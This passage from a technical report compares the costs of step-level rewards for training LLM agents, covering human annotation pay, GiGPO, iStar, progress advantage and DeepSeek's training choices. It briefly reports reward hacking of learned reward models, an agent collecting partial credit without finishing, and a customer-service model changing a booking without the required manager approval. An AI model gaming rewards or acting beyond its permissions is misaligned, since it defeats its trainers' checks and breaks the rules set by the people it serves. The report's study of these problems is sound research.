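The label 0 is for reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be down. A mistake gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the agent deletes the line at step 31 and restores it at step 35 before anything has used it, AgentProcessBench would mark the deletion as wrong and the repair as useful, while CUAStepBench would accept both.

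This rule is one reason roughly a third of steps in AgentProcessBench count as wrong, compared with about 9% in CUAStepBench, although the tasks and agents also differ. The rule can affect how useful the labels are. When Fan and colleagues used judge models to pick the best of eight attempts, removing the rule from the judges' instructions lowered success by 13 points with one judge and 6 with another, but raised it by 4 with a third.

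The annotators had computer science degrees and at least a year of experience with language models, and they had to pass a test. They were also shown the official solutions, along with labels suggested by three models, because people in pilot studies had found the harder tasks confusing and often disagreed.

Such suggestions could bias the annotators. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. The five-point drop in agreement fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the suggestions had led the original annotators to make the same errors.

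The best judge model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps, close to the 84.1% for people without suggestions, though the human figure comes from a sample. The model correctly identified the first mistake in only 65.8% of attempts. For an average step, a second human opinion may add little over a much cheaper model, but people may still be worth paying to find where an attempt went wrong.

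### Disagreement between experts

Even experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three people with 5 to more than 10 years of experience in AI. Each independently labelled every step of 289 runs in a dataset called MP-Bench. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of failure, 56.1% had one vote, 27.8% had two and only 16.2% had all three. By these figures, when one expert marked a step, each of the other two also marked it about 48% of the time.

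This is compatible with the 89.1% agreement in AgentProcessBench. That figure covers all steps, including many that are obviously fine, whereas the MP-Bench figures cover only steps that somebody considered harmful.

In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. For example, one expert thinks the agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Paying for more annotators can show how contested a label is, but it may not produce a single right answer. A developer could set a step's training penalty to the share of experts who marked it, so that a step marked by one of three experts counts less than a step marked by all three.

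### Annotation time and pay

Several datasets include enough information about annotation time to estimate roughly how long each step takes to label. In MP-Bench, each expert needed about 31 minutes per run when runs averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes when they averaged 8. The experts also wrote down why each harmful step was harmful and what the agent should have done instead.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used a more thorough process for 148 recorded attempts at coding and research tasks. The records contain 1,987 spans, each a logged operation such as a call to a model or tool. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first pass took an average of 35 minutes per attempt and four rounds of verification took another 80.

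Information about pay is much harder to find. Fan et al. say only that they paid above local standards for technical work, and In et al. say only that they paid competitive rates. Ma et al. assume $20 an hour to compare datasets, which seems low for people with years of experience in AI. The table therefore adds a column at $100 an hour, which is this report's assumption about specialist pay.

| Labelling process | Working time per step | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
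|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, published example | 40 seconds | $0.22 | $1.10 |
| MP-Bench, long runs, one expert | 56 seconds | $0.31 | $1.57 |
| MP-Bench, short runs, one expert | 105 seconds | $0.58 | $2.92 |
| MP-Bench, long runs, three experts | 2.8 minutes | $0.94 | $4.70 |
| TRAIL, first pass | 2.6 minutes | $0.87 | $4.34 |
| TRAIL, with verification | 8.6 minutes | $2.86 | $14.28 |

Human labeling costs an estimated 31 cents per step in the low case, with one expert at $20 an hour, and $14.28 in the high case, with TRAIL's full process at $100 an hour. Labeling the 50-step reference trajectory would therefore cost about $16 to $714, while producing it costs about 30 cents. The low case is 500 to 800 times the price of SeekJudge's tokens, but only about a quarter of the $1.18 per step for running eight continuations.

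Short runs take longer to label per step because the annotator has to understand the task first. The two MP-Bench averages are consistent with about nine minutes to understand the task, plus 41 seconds per step. CodeTracer reduced this start-up time by giving each annotator all 15 attempts at a task. GRPO also makes several attempts at each task, so a training run could give them all to one annotator too.

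Asking for just one label per attempt saves only some of the annotation time, because annotators still have to follow the whole record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three experts built the Who&When dataset by marking only the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed attempts. This took them 84.3 hours in total, or 27.5 minutes per attempt. At $20 an hour, each label cost about $9.20. The experts were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels and had to discuss those to resolve them.

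### Labelling every step of a training run

In a modest example, each of Wan and colleagues' runs had 75 updates, with 64 attempts per update and at most 15 steps per attempt, for a maximum of 72,000 steps.

| Expense for one run | Cost |
|---|---|
| Eight GPUs for a day at the H100 price | $566 |
| SeekJudge's tokens | $29–43 |
| Human labels, low case | $22,500 |
| Human labels, high case | $1.03 million |

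Even in the low case, human labelling would cost about 40 times as much as the GPUs. A larger run of 100 updates, with 512 attempts per update and 50 steps per attempt, would have 2.56 million steps, more than three times the number of labels in PRM800K. Labelling them would cost between $800,000 and $37 million.

The work would also be hard to schedule. In the low case, one update of the modest run needs 15 hours of labelling, but the run completes an update about every 19 minutes. To keep up, 47 people would have to label at the same time, day and night. Even then, training would have to wait for their labels or continue with older data, because one person needs about 15 minutes to label a 15-step attempt.

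It makes more sense to label a fixed set of attempts and train a judge on it. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their attempts, using reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the human labels. Its accuracy on the other 200 attempts rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The improvement may be smaller on new tasks, because the benchmark has five attempts per task, and attempts at the same task may be in both the training and test sets.

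Those 800 attempts have about 6,800 steps. Having two annotators label them at the pace of MP-Bench's short runs would cost about $8,000 at $20 an hour or $40,000 at $100. Spread over the larger run's 2.56 million steps, this comes to 0.3 to 1.6 cents per step, plus the cost of training and running the judge. Unlike labels from rollouts, human labels can be reused in later runs, though they may need additions when a better agent makes different kinds of mistakes.

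### Where developers still buy human labels

A few human labels can guide a model that labels the rest. For SeekJudge, one person labelled about 20 attempts, giving each attempt overall scores and each step a class. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly revised the judge's instructions to match these labels. Assuming 20 steps per attempt, labelling 20 attempts at MP-Bench's pace would take about seven hours, while labelling all 11,094 of SeekJudge's training attempts would take about 4,100 hours.

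Human verdicts can also help convert a judge's scores into rewards. SeekJudge normally uses about 1,000 rule-scored attempts for this, but Wan and colleagues tried a version fitted to three benchmarks instead, two of which have human verdicts. In Impress, the agent trained with this version reached 36.5% success, compared with 38.8% with the normal version and 30.4% with rewards from programmatic rules. These results cover only one agent in one application, but they suggest that a developer can reuse existing human labels instead of collecting new scores for every environment.

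Test sets need labels that don't come from the judge being tested, and CUAStepBench and AgentProcessBench were made mainly to provide them. For some tasks, a program can supply these labels. Ma and colleagues build tasks from small puzzles with known answers, so their system can label every action without a person or a judge model. They produced 5,200 labelled attempts this way, but the method only works for tasks that people can break into parts with known answers.

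Audits are the cheapest use of human labels, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the dataset. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or 10.2%. If the labels were a random sample with independent errors, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%, whatever the size of the full dataset. Checking 450 labels at 31 cents each costs about $140.

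*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses people mainly where models disagree. Three models vote on which of two actions is better, and people check some of the cases with split votes. People agreed with the models on 96 of 100 sampled cases that the models had verified. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns an agent's record into a list of steps and has a model answer the labelling questions before a person does. This could save reading time, but an auditor who wants to measure the model's errors should hide its answers until the person has finished.

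Average agreement can also hide nearly useless labels for one type of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers, people agreed with 84% of a model's step labels. A separate audit with stronger models found a kappa of 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, barely better than chance. Long attempts also need separate checks, because on the longest quarter of attempts in AgentProcessBench, judge models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by 11 to 22 points.

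## Step rewards computed from the policy: GiGPO, iStar and progress advantage

GiGPO, iStar and progress advantage score steps without annotators or a judge model. They calculate the scores from data that training already produces, such as the finished attempts, their outcome rewards and the probabilities that the agent assigned to its own actions. Their papers describe the scores as adding little or no overhead, which is true of GiGPO's added computation but less so of the other two.

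### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start with GRPO's group of attempts at one task. When the attempts are finished, GiGPO finds environment states that occurred more than once, such as the same page of search results, and compares the actions the agent took there:

step advantage = (later return of the action − average later return in its group) / *F*

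The later return is the reward that follows the action, reduced by 5% for each step of delay. *F* is either the group's standard deviation or 1. The trainer adds this step advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose two WebShop attempts reach the same results page. In the first, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the second, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. In the table, success earns a reward of 1 and *F* is 1 for both advantages.

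| Action on the results page | Later return | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Opens the wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but training still reinforces the wrong click because the agent recovered from it. The discount is most useful when every attempt succeeds, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero, while GiGPO still favours the shorter route from a shared state.

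GiGPO's step-level rewards add about 0.15% to the time each update takes. Grouping the states took 0.01 seconds per update and calculating the advantages took 0.53 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for everything else. Feng and colleagues report the overhead as less than 0.002%, probably because they added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0015. On their two H100s, the extra computation costs less than 0.0001 cents per step.

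The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with *F* set to the standard deviation.

| Task and agent size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.8% |

These gains are large and cost almost nothing. GiGPO has become a common starting point for other work. DARS builds on it, and *State2State* (2026) uses it to test whether another training method still helps when the trainer already scores individual steps.

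### When no state recurs

If a state occurs only once, its group contains a single action, so the group's average return equals that action's return and the step advantage is zero. If no state recurs, every step gets only the attempt's advantage and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

GiGPO groups actions by the current state alone, whereas the Cornell AgentPRM pools attempts only if their entire histories match. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of GiGPO's groups contained at least two actions. Early in training, many of the repeated states came from invalid actions and from agents walking in circles. By update 140, most groups had six to eight actions because the eight attempts followed much the same route. If all eight also take the same action, comparing them gives no information about the alternatives.

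Exact matches would be much rarer in the date-parser task, so GiGPO would probably behave much like GRPO there. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but a loose match can compare states that aren't equivalent. For example, if states matched whenever the repository's files were identical, every step before the first edit would fall into one group. The agent knows much more at step 12 than at step 1, and the discount alone would give the later step a higher score in a successful attempt.

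### iStar: a second model that learns from preferences

iStar doesn't need states to recur. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model alongside the agent, normally starting from the same base model. The second model never acts. It learns which attempts were better, and the system derives the step rewards from its probabilities:

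step reward = β × log(probability of the action under the second model / probability under the agent)

"The agent" is the version that produced the attempt, and β is 0.05. A positive reward means the second model assigns the action a higher probability than the agent did.

To train the second model, the system pairs a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task and minimises

loss = −log σ(*S*⁺ − *S*⁻)

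*S*⁺ is the sum of the step rewards in the successful attempt, *S*⁻ is the sum in the failed one, and the function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train models on preferences.

The loss depends only on the two sums, so a single pair can't show which steps deserve credit. The second model has to learn that from patterns across many attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that their objective corresponds to a reward function over steps, but this doesn't guarantee each step's score is right.

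In this example, one WebShop attempt succeeds and one fails, and each has two steps. The ratio is the second model's probability divided by the agent's. The system then subtracts the mean of all step rewards in the group from each step reward, divides by their standard deviation and adds the result to the attempt's advantage.

| Action | Ratio | Step reward | Step advantage | Attempt advantage | Total |
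|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: selects the right size | 4 | +0.069 | +1.63 | +1 | +2.63 |
| Success: reads the reviews | 1/2 | −0.035 | −0.82 | +1 | +0.18 |
| Failure: searches | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Failure: reads the reviews | 1/2 | −0.035 | −0.82 | −1 | −1.82 |

Reading the reviews gets almost no credit even in the successful attempt.

### What the second model costs

iStar needs no step labels and no reward model trained beforehand, but it trains a second full-sized model throughout the run. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists the absence of an explicit reward model as iStar's main advantage, which is true only of the labeling and advance training it avoids.

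A forward pass, in which a model processes an attempt and calculates probabilities, takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass needed for learning takes about twice as many. After generating the attempts, GRPO without a reference penalty needs one forward pass to record the agent's probabilities, then a forward and a backward pass to update the agent, for a total equivalent to about four forward passes. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the algorithm uses a second model that needs one forward pass to score the steps, then a forward and a backward pass for its own update. This adds the equivalent of about four more forward passes, roughly doubling the computation after generation.

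For a 7-billion-parameter agent and a reference trajectory of 100,000 tokens, iStar's extra computation takes about 14 seconds on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. This costs about 1.1 cents, or 0.02 cents per step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read the same trajectory once for 0.03 cents per step, so iStar is only slightly cheaper than a text judge. iStar's cost also grows with the size of the agent, because its second model is normally the same size.

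Training a model with the usual optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a second 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 112 gigabytes, or 14 on each of the eight A100s in these experiments. iStar therefore loses GRPO's memory savings over PPO. Liu and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest combining the two models.

### How much iStar helps

RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. The table shows success rates for 7-billion-parameter agents, averaged over three runs. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

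| Method | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

On WebShop, iStar's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead on Sokoban is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. The second model there was text-only, so it presumably scored the agent's written reasoning and moves without seeing the board.

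GiGPO's gains over GRPO here, 4 points on WebShop and almost nothing on Sokoban, were also smaller than in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

iStar matched RLOO's WebShop score after 105 updates, about half as many as RLOO needed. The saving in GPU time is smaller because each update takes longer. If generation takes 75% of an ordinary update, as in the DARS experiments, and the rest doubles, an update takes 25% longer and the twofold saving falls to about 1.6-fold. Liu and colleagues describe the overhead as relatively small and report that iStar generally did better for the same number of GPU-hours.

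In a single-run comparison on WebShop, adding the step rewards directly to the outcome reward gave 81.3% success, compared with 89.1% when advantages were calculated separately for the two types of reward. On Sokoban, training with the learned step rewards gave 93.0% success, compared with 87.5% for the environment's built-in step rewards.

iStar can also train agents for conversations, where exact states almost never recur. In SOTOPIA, agents negotiate or collaborate, and GPT-4o scores how well they achieved their goals from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, iStar raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues call these improvements of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

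### Progress advantage: comparing a model with its earlier self

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, take step scores from models that have already gone through reinforcement learning. The score, which they call progress advantage, is

progress advantage = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference is an earlier version of the same model. Many training methods penalise the model for moving too far from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

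The derivation has four steps:

1. Training maximises the expected reward minus β × log(π / π_ref), where π is the trained model's probability for an action and π_ref is the reference model's.
2. Let *Q* be the expected value of taking an action and then continuing optimally. It already averages over the ways the environment might respond.
3. The best probability for each action is π_ref × exp(*Q* / β) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
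4. Taking logarithms gives β × log(π / π_ref) = *Q* − β × log *Z*. The last term turns out to be *V*, the expected value of the state before the agent acts, so the score equals *Q* − *V*, which is the action's advantage.

Suppose the reference model gives two actions equal probability, their values are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal model chooses the better action 88% of the time. The formula then gives scores of +0.28 and −0.72, which differ by exactly 1, the true gap in value. If training stops when the model chooses the better action only 70% of the time, the scores are +0.17 and −0.26. The better action still scores higher, but the gap is only 0.42.

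The result is therefore exact only if training reached the optimum and the developer has the reference model used in that training. Both conditions are hard to check for a public model. Companies rarely release intermediate versions, so most of the comparisons use the original base model as the reference, and the ratio also reflects any other training in between. The score measures progress towards whatever the original training rewarded, which may not be the current task.

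Oh and colleagues argue that the formula also covers methods that limit each update by clipping instead of a penalty. They show that if a model's probabilities stay close to the reference's, its overall divergence from the reference is small. But clipping normally limits the change from the agent's previous version, so the agent can still drift far from the reference over a long run. Staying close also doesn't prove that the ratio equals the advantage.

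In a controlled experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Sokoban, the score selected one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. It selected a successful attempt every time when computed with the true reference, but beat a random choice by only 4.1 points with the base model as a substitute.

### Results on five benchmarks

Oh and colleagues ran experiments on five benchmarks and four model families, but not every combination. The experiments on choosing the best of eight attempts cover four benchmarks and two families. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. A greedy attempt always uses the most probable next token. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded.

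| Benchmark | Average attempt | One greedy attempt | Progress advantage | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (calling programs) | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo (email, banking, travel) | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Average | 54.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

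The average for the smaller Gemma4-4B rose from 33.1% to 38.8%. Progress advantage also beat ThinkPRM-14B, a larger process reward model trained on mathematics, which averaged 54.9% with Qwen3.5-9B and 33.6% with Gemma4-4B. On BFCLv4 and AgentDojo, however, one greedy attempt did at least as well as choosing from eight attempts.

Tests on all four families measured how well the score predicts success in customer-service tasks. They used AUROC, the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Progress advantage averaged 0.78 on airline tasks, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. Sonnet did better on retail tasks, with 0.82 against 0.69 for progress advantage. The airline test had only 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for one model ran from 0.44 to 0.96.

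These results are also somewhat optimistic, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the per-token scores and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed combination per application, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods for choosing attempts and second for predicting success, but its average rank for prediction worsened from 1.6 to 3.8.

The fifth benchmark, Who&When, is the only one that tests individual step scores. The system picked the lowest-scoring step as the decisive mistake. On one of the benchmark's two parts, the system came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task.

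### Choosing an attempt is not training an agent

All these experiments use progress advantage to assess existing attempts. None trains an agent on it, which would have different costs. When a developer needs only one result, most of the cost of assessment comes from generating extra attempts. Choosing from eight reference trajectories requires seven extra attempts, which cost about $2.10 at 30 cents each, while scoring all eight with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models costs about 5 cents.

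Using the score as a training reward would cancel the penalty that keeps the agent close to the reference policy. The training objective already subtracts β × log(π / π_ref), and the reward would add the same quantity back. The agent could then drift away from the reference, and the score would give it no new information about the task.

A developer could instead freeze the two models and use their ratio as a fixed reward. This would work like an ordinary process reward model, with the same risk that the agent learns to exploit it. iStar uses a similar ratio but updates its second model with new outcomes throughout training, so its scores can reflect the agent's current behavior.

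### What "free" leaves out

The table gives the added cost per step for a 7-billion-parameter agent and a 100,000-token reference trajectory, except for GiGPO, whose figure comes from ALFWorld.

| Method | What it needs | Added cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Outcome rewards and recurring states | Less than 0.0001 cents |
| iStar | Outcome rewards and a second model in training | 0.02 cents |
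| Progress advantage | A trained model and its stored reference | 0.01 cents |

The figure for progress advantage covers one forward pass through each model. Some GRPO set-ups, including Feng and colleagues', already calculate both probabilities for their penalty, so the score would take almost no extra compute there. Otherwise, the developer has to keep both models in memory, which takes about 36 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-9B.

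The table excludes the cost of the outcome reward. A developer who already trains with GRPO has to pay for that anyway, so the step scores add little expense. But in a new domain with no reliable check, someone must build one or pay for a judge before using GiGPO or iStar. At the earlier estimates, a $1,000 human-built task alone adds 6.25 cents per step, about 300 times the cost of iStar's second model.

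Errors in the outcome reward become errors in the step scores. Suppose two WebShop attempts take different actions on the same page and both then buy a suitable product, but the check accepts only one purchase. If the purchase comes one step later, GiGPO gives the action in the accepted attempt a step advantage of +0.48 and the other action −0.48, although both were right. iStar would pair the rejected attempt, as the failure, with the accepted one and learn to prefer the accepted one. A progress advantage score can contain similar errors from the model's original training, whose reward outside developers usually can't inspect.

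### Evidence on longer and more realistic tasks

Feng and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld (at most 50 steps), WebShop (at most 15) and two small visual games. Liu and colleagues used WebShop, a small Sokoban board and conversations. Oh and colleagues used more realistic customer-service and office tasks, but only to assess attempts, not to train agents. None of the three papers trains an agent on software repositories or full desktops.

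Liu and colleagues found that GiGPO and RLOO became less stable as training continued and sometimes got worse, while iStar kept improving. This agrees with the DARS experiments, in which GiGPO's success on ALFWorld with the smaller agent fell after 200 updates.

On a 50-step coding task, iStar would still score each step separately, but its second model would have to infer which of the 50 steps mattered from a single preference between two attempts. In WebShop, an attempt has at most 15 steps.

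## What large training runs pay for

Most experiments with step-level rewards use small models and modest budgets, so they don't show what developers choose when they train a large model. The clearest published account of such a choice is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which explains why the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up while training a model to reason.

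R1 writes one long answer without acting in an environment, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. R1-Zero, its first version, learned with GRPO from two rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the model's code against tests. The format reward only required the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended. R1's training also used learned reward models to score finished responses to general requests.

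### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards

DeepSeek gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline.

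The DeepSeek-R1 paper concludes that a process reward model (PRM) is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that these advantages are limited compared with the extra computation it requires in large-scale training. The paper also says that its own failure with PRMs doesn't prove such methods can't work.

DeepSeek publishes no figures for that extra computation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, notes that DeepSeek doesn't say when it made the attempts relative to R1-Zero. It is therefore unclear whether a PRM was ever an alternative to the final training method.

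Running a PRM would have added little to the computation for training R1-Zero, by a rough estimate. The training had 10,400 updates of 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs, and took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. That is 68 GPU-seconds per output, or 3.8 cents at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes. A PRM as large as R1 could process a 12,000-token output in about 2 GPU-seconds at the speed assumed earlier for iStar, adding 3% to the computation. At a quarter of that speed, it would add 13%.

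Labels are a more likely source of high costs. At PRM800K's labeling pace and a wage of $20 an hour, one human label costs 22 cents, almost six times as much as generating and training on a whole R1-Zero output. Labels from extra continuations would also have been expensive, and DeepSeek would have had to replace them as the model improved.

The first reason applies less to agents, because an action and the environment's response form a natural step. Judges' low scores on CUAStepBench show that the second reason still applies.

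The DeepSeek-R1 report's example of reward hacking involves a reward model that scored whole responses for helpfulness. During training, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This is evidence that learned rewards in general can be hacked, but not that step-level rewards are more vulnerable. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage.

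### What later reports disclose

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a specialist model for each domain, trained with GRPO. Rules or test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the model in training scores its own trajectories against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek therefore needs no separate reward model and only a few human labels, though a model that judges its own attempts may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

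By September 2026, DeepSeek was putting most of its post-training effort into tasks and checks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), every task comes with an environment and a verification system. To build a coding task, one agent chooses a starting point in a repository and designs the evaluation, including tests that should fail before the change and pass afterwards. Another agent builds the container and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and loopholes in the results, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

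The reward can include terms besides success. A length penalty discourages long reasoning, and it is smaller when the user asks for more effort. If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as a failure and the system sends the trainer a "repercussion" signal. When several agents work together, they receive a bonus for delegating and communicating and a penalty for unnecessary delay. These terms depend on how the attempt went, but DeepSeek doesn't describe a separate score for each step.

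| Report | Main rewards | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Answer checks and code tests; learned reward models for general requests | Format, consistent language |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests; rubric scores from a judge | Length penalty |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | A verification system for each task | Length penalty, crash signal, team bonus and delay penalty |

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to the scale, variety and checkability of its tasks and environments. The model solves 74.2% of tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash, although V4.1-Flash also has a new base model. Training without step-level rewards can evidently produce a very strong agent, but the report doesn't compare this method with step-level rewards, which might have improved the agent further.

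DeepSeek's choices may not be typical. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trains its agents with a system called Forge. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), Forge records each state, action and observation separately and passes them to the trainer. This would make it easy to attach a reward to any step, but a system with this design could also train on outcomes alone.

Microsoft has reported good results from outcome rewards on a much smaller scale. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an environment for customer-service agents that checks the records an agent leaves behind. In one task, company policy required a manager's approval to change a hotel booking, but a 27-billion-parameter model changed the booking without it in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 updates with rewards based on the final records, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20. Across the benchmark's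 507 tasks, the number on which the model succeeded in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 after training.

### A signal for every token

DeepSeek does use a detailed training signal in another form. After training its specialists, it combines them into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model (the student) makes its own attempts, and at every token, training moves its probabilities towards those of a specialist (the teacher). V4 had more than ten teachers, and V4.1-Flash had over 40.

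A simpler version of this method uses an advantage for each token:

advantage = log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

This closely resembles the ratios in iStar and progress advantage. DeepSeek found that comparing the two models' probabilities for only the token the student wrote was noisy and often unstable, so it compares them for every possible token.

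The distillation signal measures the student's agreement with the teacher rather than success at the task, so it isn't quite a step-level reward. It can still mark one command as unlikely to help and another as a good choice, even within the same failed attempt. The teacher learned to make these distinctions mainly from outcome rewards and rubric scores, and distillation passes them on in much finer detail.

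The marginal cost is low. Processing the 100,000-token reference trajectory with one teacher the size of V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, takes about 25 seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier. That costs 2 cents, or 0.04 cents per step, about as much as SeekJudge's tokens. Training the teachers costs far more, but a laboratory that wants specialists has to train them anyway.

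### How often the agent has to succeed

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. This is why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted agents to pass at least 2–3% of the time, or to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With a pass rate of *p* and a group of *n* attempts,

chance that every attempt fails = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 1% pass rate, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%. The table's last column gives the average spending for each group of 64 that contains a success, assuming 30 cents per attempt.

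| Pass rate | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | All 128 fail | Cost per group of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 28% | $40 |
| 2% | 72% | 27% | 8% | $26 |
| 3% | 61% | 14% | 2% | $22 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | $19 |

A group of 64 costs $19.20, so at a 1% pass rate the developer spends about $21 on useless groups for every useful one. When exactly one attempt succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +7.9 and each failure −0.13, so a rare success strongly affects the update. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis use groups of 64 for writing GPU code.

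Step-level rewards could make the failed groups useful. A text judge that reads each attempt once at DeepSeek-V4-Flash's April price could score all 64 for about 90 cents, less than a twentieth of what they cost to produce. But the entire signal would then come from the judge, and its errors would go uncorrected because no attempt succeeded. The agent might learn to collect credit for partial progress without ever finishing, as happened with an early version of DARS.

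A developer can also make the task easier or set it aside for later. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the agent may start to solve the hardest ones after learning from the others. DeepSeek's repair agent adjusts evaluations that are too easy or too hard. Pass rates can also fall during training. In one SemiAnalysis run, the number of groups without a success jumped after the first update, and the model recovered slowly.

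### How much one outcome can teach

Even a group of attempts that includes successes provides little information for the computation it uses. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token of pre-training provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits late in training. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt. An attempt at a reasoning problem may take more than 10,000 tokens, and a long agent task may take a million, so the information per unit of computation can be about a million times lower than in pre-training.

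An attempt provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 10% pass rate it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08, which is another reason to avoid very hard tasks.

Labeling each of 50 steps correct or wrong would raise the maximum information per attempt from one bit to 50. If 9% of steps are wrong, as in CUAStepBench, and errors are independent, the maximum is about 22 bits. Ord agrees that partial credit could help but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. These maximums also ignore how useful the information is. Learning whether an agent completed its task is almost always more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

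A low limit on information doesn't prove that outcome rewards need many more attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its known outcome, then train on those estimated rewards. For a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing actions, the error in its estimated total reward is at most proportional to

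*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*R* / δ) / *N*)

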